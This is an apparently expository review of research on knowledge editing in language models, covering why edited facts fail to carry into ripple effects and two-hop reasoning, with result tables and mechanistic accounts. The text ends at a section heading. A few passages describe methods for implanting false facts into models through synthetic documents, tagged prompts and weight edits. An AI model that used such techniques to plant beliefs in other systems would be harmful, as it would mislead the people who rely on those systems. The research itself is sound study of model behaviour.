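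*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for familiar editors, but every editor in its tests wrote related facts as well as the original edit. The table compares scores for Llama 3 on popular subjects. The composition column combines the two compositionality tests. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

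| Study | Editor | Related facts also edited? | Logical generalisation | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | MEMIT | No | 18.6% | 34.3% |
| Dong and colleagues | LoRA | No | 23.7% | 41.7% |
| Dong and colleagues | MEMIT | Yes | 58.7% | 37.4% |
| Dong and colleagues | LoRA | Yes | 65.7% | 51.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | MEMIT | Yes | 58.3% | 38.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | AlphaEdit | Yes | 60.5% | 43.2% |
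| Huang and colleagues | SUIT | Yes | 61.6% | 48.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | JNO | Yes | 72.1% | 58.2% |

The two studies differ in other ways, such as whether they undid each edit before making the next. Still, MEMIT's logical score is almost the same in both when it also edits the related facts, and about 40 points lower when it doesn't. AlphaEdit and SUIT show a similar gap between Huang and colleagues' results and Park and colleagues'. The newer figures mainly measure how well an editor can write a group of related facts without one disturbing another.

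JNO, Huang and colleagues' own method, is designed to do this. It computes the new values for the whole group together and rejects an edit if too many of the planned values fail to produce the intended answers. It rejected 3.7% of the requested edits, and the scores include those rejected edits. Even with JNO, Llama 3 missed more than a quarter of the logical consequences and about two-fifths of the questions that required combining the new fact with another one.

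## Why an edited fact can be stated but not used in the next step

The editing benchmarks show that a model can often state a new fact without being able to use it, but they don't show why. Most explanations come from experiments that examine a model's internals while it answers a two-hop question without a chain of thought. These explanations differ on whether the problem lies in the bridge entity, the second fact or the layer that holds the edit.

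### Two lookups in one pass

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If it answers immediately, it has to do both lookups in a single pass through its layers. The layers run in a fixed order, so the second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the two lookups in six open models with between 6.9 and 70 billion weights. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and, for each model, discarded those it could answer by a shortcut, such as by saying "Yoko Ono" when asked only for the spouse of "the performer". To find out what a vector inside the model represents, they copied it into a different prompt that lists names followed by short descriptions, then let the model continue. If they copied the vector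 from the word "Imagine" and the model began to describe John Lennon, the vector at that word already represented the bridge entity.

On questions that the models answered correctly, this method found the bridge entity at the end of the song title (or its equivalent) in 46% to 75% of cases, usually in the early layers. In a 40-layer Llama 2 model, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last word of the question around layer 17. Between those points, attention layers carried information about the bridge entity from the title to the end of the question. So these models chain facts internally at least some of the time, which the one-layer models in the proofs could not do.

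This arrangement can fail if the model identifies the bridge entity too late, because the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this with *back-patching*. They took a vector from a later layer, ran the question again and inserted the vector at the same word in an earlier layer, so the model could use the layers in between a second time. On questions where the model knew both facts but failed to chain them, back-patching produced the right answer for at least one pair of layers in 32% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and the word patched.

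These figures are upper bounds, because the team tried many pairs of layers and counted a case as a success if any one pair worked. The evidence about timing is mixed. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the bridge entity appeared around layer 9 when the model answered correctly and around layer 12 when it failed. It also appeared later in failures in three other models, but slightly earlier in the remaining two. The bridge entity appearing too late probably explains some failures, but not all.

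### The two-hop curse

When a model answers a question about Lennon and Ono, the answer may have appeared in its training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) ruled this out by using invented facts. The paper was originally called *The Two-Hop Curse*, and other researchers still use that name for the effect.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 693 pairs of facts. One pair stated that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the two facts in a pair appeared in separate documents. For 450 of the pairs, the models also trained on a two-hop question that combined both facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written reasoning. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

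All four models learned the separate facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could reason in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where the team could measure answer probabilities, the correct answers were no more probable than answers shuffled at random among the questions, so there was no sign of partial success.

When a model reasons in writing, the name "Hay" becomes part of its input. Without that step, the model needs an internal representation of Hay that works both as the result of one lookup and as the starting point of the next. Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on Russ's marriage produces a representation that is suited to outputting the word "Hay" but may not work for looking up facts about Hay. Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse to a similar mismatch.

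The team tried two direct repairs, and both failed. One put the facts in the right order by training the marriages only into the first 12 or so layers of Llama 3 and the birthplaces only into the next 12. They point out that if order were the only problem, accuracy should have been around 50% without the repair, because facts placed at random would be in the right order about half the time. The other repair added a training signal for forming the bridge entity in a middle layer. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

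The models did better when both facts were in the prompt or in the same training document. The improvement from sharing a training document is weaker evidence of chaining, because the model can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing from a document that mentions one and then the other.

The most informative success came from combining new facts with old ones. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 on facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked questions such as what year her favourite language was released. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, but answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions. That is still well above chance, and the model could not have used a shortcut, because nobody had ever written about these people. So a model can use a fine-tuned fact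 as a premise without writing out its reasoning, but it does so much less often than it should.

### What fine-tuning leaves at the bridge

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why a model can state an edited fact but not use it in the next step. Shi used LoRA fine-tuning to make edits from MQuAKE in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, treating each test case separately.

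The results depend heavily on which fact in the chain was edited. If it was the last one, the answer is the newly trained word itself, and models edited by plain fine-tuning answer 81% to 89% of these questions correctly. If the first fact was edited and the second was not, the model has to use the new object to recall something it already knew. Shi's main test has 213 questions of this second kind, such as one asking for the head of state of a person's new country.

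| | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |

After fine-tuning, the models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts, and they already knew 86% to 91% of the second facts before it. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain a score of 30%. Training on practice questions that use the new fact hardly changed the result (27% to 34%). As the first row shows, these models chain their own unedited facts only about half the time on this test, so the edit lowers the score from just over 50% to 30%.

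To see what had gone wrong, Shi first recorded each unedited model's vector for an entity named in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". Shi then gave the edited model the two-hop question and measured how far its vector at the end of the phrase describing the bridge ("the country of citizenship of" some person) was from the recorded one. This distance is the squared distance between the two vectors divided by the squared length of the recorded one, so 0 means they are identical. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5's 28 layers, the typical distance from the new entity rose from 0.70 before the edit to 0.79 after it. In most questions, the vector was still closer to the old entity than to the new one.

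So fine-tuning changed what the model said about the person's country but did not make the model represent the new country when it read "that person's country". Consistent with this, some wrong answers followed from the old entity. After an edit moved gelato's origin to Portugal, for example, the model still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. In between 25% and 56% of the errors, the model named the intermediate entity instead, such as answering "Latvia" when asked for the official language of the country where a person had been given new citizenship by an edit.

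Shi then inserted the unedited model's representation of the new entity at the bridge, in one of the middle layers, and changed nothing else. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from between 21% and 28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. Llama 3 reached 35% to 45% and Qwen3 reached 45% to 51%. On the same questions, the unedited models scored 51% (Qwen2.5), 43% (Llama 3) and 45% (Qwen3) with their original facts, so the insertion returned most of the edited models to roughly their original accuracy. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one never gave more than 20%, and inserting the right entity in a late layer didn't help.

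Shi concludes that the second lookup still works and that fine-tuning stores the fact in the wrong form, as a word to say instead of an entity to look things up about. The model can produce the new fact as a conclusion but mostly can't use it as a premise.

### Writing the fact in a usable form

If this diagnosis is right, it should be enough to train the bridge phrase to represent the new entity. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the loss that measures the same distance as before:

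L_read = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²

Here d is a description such as "the country of citizenship of Ann", and h(d) is the edited model's vector at the end of it. The target e(o) is the unedited model's vector for the new object, Norway, in "This is about Norway". Both come from the same layer, the one after which the rest of the question no longer needs to draw on the bridge (layer 24 in Qwen2.5). A second term, L_keep, does the same for three other people but holds their vectors where they were, so that Ben does not become Norwegian too. The full loss is

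L = L_LM + 3(L_read + L_keep)

where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss on the edited statement and its paraphrases.

With this loss, the models scored 71%, 62% and 63%, higher than their scores on their original facts. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights scored 78%, compared with 61% on its original facts and 38% after plain fine-tuning. On Balesni and colleagues' questions about fictional people and real things, Llama 3 improved from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question names the real thing.

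These gains are stronger evidence of integration than ChainEdit's, because LEGIBLE doesn't train the model on the consequences of the edit. The model gets from Ann to Norway's head of state by combining the edit with a fact it already had, as an integrated system should. The training descriptions resemble phrases in the test questions, but only about a quarter of the questions contain a description word for word, and the models did about as well on the rest.

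Shi also changed only the target vector. Pulling the bridge towards the vector that makes the model output the new word gave scores of 22% to 23%, and pulling it towards the vector for the word as raw input gave 25% to 27%. Both are below the score for plain fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the form of the representation matters, not just the extra training at that position.

The repair is far from complete, though. The usual scoring accepts the right answer anywhere in a short reply and takes the better of two versions of the question. Under a stricter rule, LEGIBLE scored 50%, 45% and 53%, compared with 35%, 30% and 37% for the models' original facts. LEGIBLE also damages facts about other subjects with the same relation. Of those the unedited models knew, the edited models kept 66%, 46% and 62%. Plain fine-tuning kept even fewer, but changing Ann's country with LEGIBLE will still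 quite often change the answer about someone else's.

Shi thinks that models fail to use their own facts for the same reason they fail to use edited ones. To test this, Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5 already had, without changing their content. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89% on new two-hop questions that went through the same bridges, counting only questions where the model knew both facts. Plain fine-tuning on the same text reduced it to 57%. So models seem to have difficulty using facts as premises even before any editing, and ordinary fine-tuning makes this worse.

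### Edits in the wrong layer

AlphaEdit does almost as well as the unedited models in Shi's main test, although it was not designed to change the bridge. It writes the new fact into early layers under the subject's name, which moves the bridge partway towards the new entity. But it answered only 2% to 12% of questions in which the edited fact comes second in the chain, because these questions describe the edited subject without naming it. This result makes AlphaEdit's score of zero on RippleEdits' Compositionality II more credible, although that score comes from only 100 edits.

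In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layer matters. They used ROME to write the same facts into different layers of GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and prompted the model to answer immediately. In the table, "recalled" means that the model gave the new answer to a reworded question about the edited fact alone.

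| Layers edited | First fact edited: recalled | First fact edited: two-hop | Second fact edited: recalled | Second fact edited: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

Edits to the first fact work best in early layers, as we'd expect if the first lookup happens there. But recall also falls sharply when the edit is made in later layers, so part of the decline is unrelated to chaining. Edits to the second fact are better evidence, because two-hop accuracy rises from 3.9% to 10.0% as the edit moves to later layers, even though recall falls by more than half.

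He and colleagues propose writing a copy of the fact into several layers, so that one is likely to be in the right place. With six copies, average two-hop accuracy rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. I doubt this shows much about chaining, because the whole gain comes from edits to the second fact, where the right answer is the new object itself. They report that ROME edits lead the model to give the new object whatever the question. For edits to the first fact, where repeating the new object doesn't help, six copies did worse than one. In a separate test, 17.0% of facts about similar subjects survived with six copies, compared with 76.3% with one copy in layer 5.

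Layer order probably matters for edits like ROME's, which put a fact in one place. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Balesni and colleagues trained facts into the right layers and still found that models didn't chain them.

### Facts that do not reach the middle layers

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, agree that the model stores the fact but fails to use it, though they locate the problem in a different place. They fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts that were mostly new to the models. For example, one fact was that the drug mecasermin targets the protein IGFBP3, and another was that IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required combining two of them.

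Dai and colleagues then took the vectors at the name of the first entity (here, "embryo") from one layer and inserted them into another while the model answered the same question. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the biomedical questions rose from 8–18% to 32–54%. In the three Qwen models, inserting vectors from an unrelated fact gave at most 19%. The useful vectors came from early and late layers and worked when inserted into middle ones. Dai and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stores a fact in the early and late layers, while chaining facts depends on the middle ones. Once the model can recall the fact, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to move the information.

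To remedy this, Dai and colleagues train the middle layers to resemble later ones at the entity's name. This nearly doubled chaining accuracy in two Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models. On Shi's account, this is the wrong target because the late layers encode a word to output. When Shi tried the method on the 213 MQuAKE questions, it scored 23%, 11% and 25%, worse than plain fine-tuning. This favours Shi's account for edits, but the comparison isn't quite fair to Dai and colleagues, because their chains consist of two newly learned facts, while Shi's combine a new fact with an old one.

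### When the second fact is the problem

The nature of the second fact matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, attribute the failure to the second lookup, which Shi considers intact. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 facts about invented entities. The training data also included two-hop questions with answers, built from 95% of the facts, while the other 5% appeared only on their own.

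After long training, the model could often use one of these isolated facts as the first step of a new chain, but it never learned to use one as the second. The bridge entity did not cause this failure, because a well-trained model usually still gave the right answer when the team replaced the bridge's vector with one for the same entity from a different fact, including an isolated fact.

One explanation is that the later layers don't learn facts that appear only in isolation. When the model answers a question about one such fact, the early layers find the answer, and the later layers only have to convert it into an output word. In a two-hop question, the second lookup has to happen in the later layers, where the fact is missing.

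This suggests letting the model use its early layers twice. Zhang and colleagues built a looped model, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the second lookup can use what the first four layers learned. The loop works roughly like back-patching, but it applies to every question instead of selected ones. Accuracy with an isolated second fact rose from near chance to 97% if the first fact had appeared in other chains, and to 84% if it was isolated too. On natural-language questions from Wikidata, looped models of the same type scored 79% and 66%.

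*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a related failure, in which a model learns the two facts through separate features that don't connect. Adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself let small models chain the facts. These examples are much like the "A is A" statements that helped with reversal.

Shi and Zhang may both be right, because they tested different kinds of chains. Shi's second facts, such as who leads Norway, came from ordinary training, where the model probably met them in many contexts and may have learned them in its later layers as well. In Zhang's failures, the model had only ever seen the second fact alone. Balesni and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since accuracy was at chance when both facts were new and about 20% when a new fact was followed by an old one. If so, a better-written bridge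 may be enough to combine an edit with old knowledge, but not to combine two recently learned facts. LEGIBLE does score 85% to 89% on chains of two edited facts, but this doesn't settle the question, because the right answer there is a word that the model has just learned to say.

### Edits that spread to the wrong places

These accounts try to explain why an edit doesn't carry over to the facts that follow from it. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, also ask why edits affect sentences they shouldn't. They propose that an edit spreads to another fact to the extent that the two depend on the same weights.

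A short calculation shows why this is plausible. Let P(x) be the probability of the desired answer to the edited question and P(y) the probability of some answer to another question. A small training step that raises P(x) changes the weights by η∇P(x), where ∇P(x) is the gradient and η the step size. To a first approximation, P(y) then changes by

η ∇P(x) · ∇P(y)

The change is large if the two gradients point in similar directions and zero if they are perpendicular, regardless of whether y follows from x.

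Qin and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients for edited facts and those for related facts from RippleEdits. They edited GPT-2 XL and a Llama 2 model with ROME and MEMIT. The similarity correlated strongly with how well an edit spread to the related facts, with a coefficient of up to 0.85.

Gradient similarity also helps to explain some strange errors. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original statement and its negation have very similar gradients, and an edit that made one more probable raised the probability of the other almost in proportion. Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, a model could also answer "Syria", because the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Shi's models made the same kind of mistake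 when they named a country instead of its head of state. In a bilingual model, the gradients for the same fact in English and Chinese were nearly perpendicular, and an edit in one language mostly failed to change the answer in the other.

So an edit can spread to a sentence that contradicts the new fact but not to a translation of that fact. On this account, even a correct change in a related answer is weak evidence of inference, because it may only show that the two answers share weights. However, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. ROME and MEMIT also don't take simple gradient steps, so the calculation above applies to them only loosely.

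## What a failed edit can be blamed on

Suppose an edit changes Ann's nationality to Norwegian, but when asked who her head of state is, the model names the head of state of her old country. We have to consider other explanations before treating this as evidence about how well the model integrates what it knows. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, name three possible causes. The editing method may have changed the weights badly. The model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, however it acquires them. Or it may not aim at consistency at all, because it learned to imitate the many people who wrote its training text. We can't tell which explanation is right from a failed edit alone.

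A failed edit would show a lack of inferential integration only if it resulted from the model's inability to keep its beliefs consistent. If the editing tool is at fault, the failure is evidence about the tool. If the model only imitates its sources, it may, like a library, have no beliefs to change.

Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with editing: five about what an edited model should do, three about building fair tests, and four about whether models have editable beliefs. Several of these problems are reasons not to blame the model when it fails a ripple test.

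### Whether the answer was wrong

A failed test is no evidence of a fault if the expected answer doesn't follow from the edit. What follows from new information depends on background beliefs, which Hase and colleagues illustrate with a puzzle about ravens. Suppose all the ravens you have seen are black, and you believe that only one object in the world remains unseen. If that object is a green apple, you can be certain that all ravens are black. But if you believe that billions of objects remain unseen, seeing the apple gives you almost no evidence about ravens. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation, so we can't call a model's conclusion irrational without knowing what else it believes.

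They write that no earlier work on editing had considered this. That is a little unfair to Cohen and colleagues, who kept only the RippleEdits test questions for which the model had shown the relevant knowledge beforehand. But this filter checks only for the beliefs an inference needs, not for others that might count against the conclusion.

Some edits also fit many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Philosophers have no agreed method for deciding which of these worlds is closest to ours, so it is unclear what probability an edited model should give to Obama's being American. MQuAKE has a less obvious version of this problem. One edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and the expected answer relies on his job at the University of Glasgow. But Watt worked there in the eighteenth century, and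 no one can say where he would have worked if he had made a film in 2008. ChainEdit's rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse also has many exceptions.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) address this in *Believe It or Not* by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the new fact is true. If the new fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

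Most edits come with no source, evidence or conversation. A typical one consists of the words "The Space Needle is in" and the answer "London". A person told this would want to know whether someone had moved the tower, and might reasonably not believe it. The prompt version of RippleEdits gave the model slightly more context by asking it to imagine that the new fact was true. Its better scores may be partly due to that instruction, as well as to the fact being in the prompt rather than in the weights.

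These excuses cover only some of the failures. If Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince must be his sibling, whatever else is true. Another edited model answered "Syria" to a question about Leonardo DiCaprio that called for a language, and no background belief makes "Syria" the name of a language.

### Gradient steps as news

A person who hears that Ann has become Norwegian can think about what follows, but editing a model just raises the probability of "Norway" after "Ann is a citizen of". Hase and colleagues ask why a few steps of gradient descent should amount to a rational change of belief. The training text and the human judgments that developers use to make a model more truthful are both fixed collections, so neither gives the model practice at being given information that contradicts what it learned earlier and working out what else has to change.

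A model may well have learned to reason from new information it reads, since the training text contains many examples of people doing so, but a weight edit bypasses reading. Even a person whose beliefs are well integrated might give patchy answers if a surgeon installed a belief by adjusting a few connections in the brain.

Hase and colleagues mention one sign that models have some ability of this kind, which is that during fine-tuning they sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative. Models can also learn to accept what they are told. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents that took some false fact for granted, with the fact stated in a tag before each document. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new ones without mentioning the tag in 86% of its responses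 to simple questions, up from 9% before training. Part of this gain may only be that the model stopped citing the tag. The new facts were in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to reason from changes to its weights.

If models imitate their sources, the missing context also leaves it unclear whose belief the edit changes. A model that can write as a physicist, a novelist or a conspiracy theorist might adopt the new fact in one voice and not in another. In one possible example, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents about the inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Either imitation or poor integration could explain this behaviour. Hase and colleagues think that training for truthfulness pushes models towards a single view of the world, though nobody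 knows how far.

### Editors that try to leave other facts alone

Limited spread is partly a design goal. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021), a network learns to make edits by minimising a sum of five terms:

L = λ₁L(edited fact) + λ₂L(paraphrases) + λ₃L(consequences) + λ₄KL(similar facts) + λ₅KL(random facts)

The λs are weights. The first three terms reward right answers, and the last two, the KL terms, penalise any change in the model's answer probabilities. For example, an edit about whether vipers are vertebrates should also affect whether they have brains, but not whether they are venomous. It is much easier to specify what an edit should leave alone than what it should change, because the KL terms need only the model's old answers, while the term for consequences requires someone to work out what follows from each edit. Only one of the four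 datasets came with that information.

Many later editing methods optimize an objective that has no term for an edit's consequences. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the objective most of them share, which has one term for the new answer and one for preserving other outputs. They argue that aiming for this kind of precision conflicts with learning what the new statement means, because the objective covers when to give a new answer such as "English" but not when to avoid it. After edits with MEMIT, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 98.2% of the direct questions in one dataset, but also to 69.4% of questions containing "not", such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". When the team instead edited in negated statements, such as that her mother language is *not* English, the model gave the negated answer (in this example, "English") to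 81.5% of the ordinary questions.

The claim that all nine editors tested collapse on all four datasets is too strong, because on one dataset Llama 3 gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated questions. Wrong answers to negated questions could also reflect the model's own trouble with "not". The edits made with negated statements are better evidence against the editors, because those methods search for whatever change makes the model output "English", and the "not" has little effect on the search.

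Some results show a trade-off between locality and spread. In Park and colleagues' test, AlphaEdit scored perfectly on preservation but low on logical generalisation. However, it scored only 0.597 on questions about the subject's other properties, so it did not leave everything else unchanged. Huang and colleagues measured both effects for five editors on GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

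GLAME, an editor that uses a graph of related facts, had the most spread (68.2%) and the least damage (54.5%), so spread does not always come at the expense of locality. The conflict seems to come from how editors work rather than from the two aims themselves. Huang and colleagues found that edits disturbed more facts when those facts had keys close to the edited fact's key, and a fact with a nearby key need not follow from the edit.

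### Comparing an edited model with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues removed the doubt about which answers are right by building a small world in which they could calculate them. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and made some depend on others, so that where someone studied, for example, affects their likely occupation. They generated ten sentences for each fact. Some contained errors, such as a wrong occupation, but at least six of the ten gave the most probable answer. They added sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and sentences stating that a claim is true or false. They then trained a model with 83 million weights from scratch on this text, and it memorised over 90% of the facts.

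The ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model that estimates probabilities by counting sentences in the same text. For a woman called Grace, it calculates

p(occupation | Grace) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | Grace)

where the sum runs over all schools. Suppose that 70% of the statements about one school's graduates call them architects, compared with 10% for another school. If Grace has a 5% chance of having attended the first school and a 95% chance of having attended the second, her probability of being an architect is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 13%. An edit that swaps the two chances raises it to 67%. The Bayesian model treats each edit as just enough new evidence to make the edited fact at least 95% probable.

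The experimenters edited the language model with a form of fine-tuning very similar to ROME and ran 5,000 test cases. The table shows how often the language model's answers agreed with the Bayesian model's before and after the edit. The last two columns cover only edits that should have changed the answer about a dependent fact.

| Question | All edits: before | All edits: after | Dependent answer should change: before | Dependent answer should change: after |
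|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| A dependent fact, same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| Same relation, another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Another relation, another subject | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |

The fall from 97% to 1% is about what we would see if the model had kept giving its old answers, because the right answers had changed. So the edit hardly spread, and the fall need not mean that it damaged the model.

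This is weaker evidence of irrationality than it seems. The formula estimates Grace's occupation from her school alone and gives no special weight to the sentences about her own job. That is correct in the artificial world, where everyone from the same school has the same distribution of occupations. But the language model had been trained on several sentences stating that she was a Hollywood producer. A human who read those sentences and then learned that she had studied somewhere else would have little reason to conclude that she was a politician, as the Bayesian model did. The language model could also have memorised people's occupations without learning how they depend on education, since the text stated them directly. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models would have been reasonable choices.

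A simpler test in the same experiment avoids these objections. The probability that a model gives to "San Salvador University" as the place where Grace studied should match the probability it gives to "true" when shown the complete statement. The two differed by 0.40 on average before editing and by 0.52 after. No background belief could justify this gap, since both questions concern the same fact. Most of the gap existed before the edit, so it comes mainly from the model rather than the editing method.

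The model was tiny, and Hase and colleagues expect that a larger one might do better. But larger models show a similar gap after editing. When Liu and colleagues edited a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with MEMIT, it gave the new answer to 93.4% of direct questions in one dataset but labeled only 37.3% of the corresponding statements true.

### Failures without an editor

These failures could all be artefacts of editing, and the best evidence for this comes from comparing different methods on the same model. Slocum and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, using a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit, or fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents. They then tested it on tasks where the fact mattered indirectly, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model often used the new fact after the prompt or the documents,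 but mostly failed to after AlphaEdit. The documents may have spelled out some of the consequences, but AlphaEdit clearly caused much of the failure.

The editing method can't be to blame for every failure, because related failures occur in models that haven't been edited. Coda-Forno and colleagues and many others found reversal failures after ordinary next-token training. Models can also fail to chain facts together after ordinary training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled about 97% of the single facts but answered only about 1% of questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. Training on two-hop questions raised this to 8% at most, unless the original training text had already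 combined facts about the same people.

Models can also fail to combine facts that are all in the prompt, so storage in the weights isn't always the obstacle. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. Models trained on a trillion tokens could nearly always repeat a stated year. But when they had to work out a year from a same-year statement without writing out the intermediate step, nearly all scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did better, at about 50%.

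Larger models have become much better at chaining well-known facts, though unevenly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that the best models they tested could combine two facts 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models without written reasoning on a newer set of two-hop questions and reports 9.7% for GPT-4, 31% for Claude Opus 4 and 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that the model can manage roughly four or five steps, even when some of the facts are fairly obscure.

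We can estimate how many failures the editor caused by comparing models before and after editing. GPT-J failed 59.5% of MQuAKE's chained questions before editing and 92.6% after ROME edits, so nearly two-thirds of the failures would probably have happened anyway. In Shi's tests of newer models, the failure rate rose from just under 50% to 70%. These proportions would differ for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at chained questions before editing.

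This discount does not apply to the reversal evidence, because those experiments involve no editing. It applies in part to Balesni and colleagues' results on pairs of new facts. They used ordinary fine-tuning instead of a targeted editor, but fine-tuning may also store facts in a poor form, as Shi argues. That concern does not apply to Karmim and colleagues' models, which learned everything from scratch, though they were very small. The discount is largest for the evidence from targeted edits. If an edited model gives Ann's nationality as Norwegian but outputs the wrong head of state, it may still have been able, before the edit, to get from a person's country to its head of state.

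## Conditions under which new knowledge does reach its consequences

Some ways of giving a language model new information work much better than targeted edits. But a model that gets a consequence right may not have inferred it, because its training may have included the consequence itself or questions very similar to those in the test. A correct answer is evidence of inferential integration only if the model used the new fact as a premise.

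### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Models can usually reverse a fact, or draw a simple conclusion from it, when the fact is in the prompt. The comparisons that show this slightly favor prompting over training, because the prompt often held only the fact that the question needed, while the model had to learn dozens or thousands of facts in training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison fairer by putting the whole training set, or a large sample of it, into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

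The model answered nearly all the reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning on them. The scoring compared the probabilities of four names, so guessing would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than that because it always assigned higher probabilities to names that had come last in the training sentences. Its score therefore reflects this learned bias as well as its failure to infer the reversed facts.

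The team also built a test with a richer structure. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense ("gruds" for dogs, "abmes" for mammals, "rony" for warm-blooded) and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. A model that has read that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony should conclude that gruds are rony. Putting the articles in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning on them, both for reversals and for two-step inferences like this one. It hardly helped when the articles gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else about the category from that fact.

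Here fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, an exception to the reversal curse. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the other facts helped. If a model is trained on the facts that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact makes "eagles are a type of bird" more likely even if the model never reverses the first. They describe this route as associative rather than logical.

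They then gave a model the training text in its prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The resulting model often did better than one with the facts in its prompt. This method is useful, but the inference happens before training, so afterwards the model only needs to recall a conclusion that was in its training data.

### Retrieving the original text

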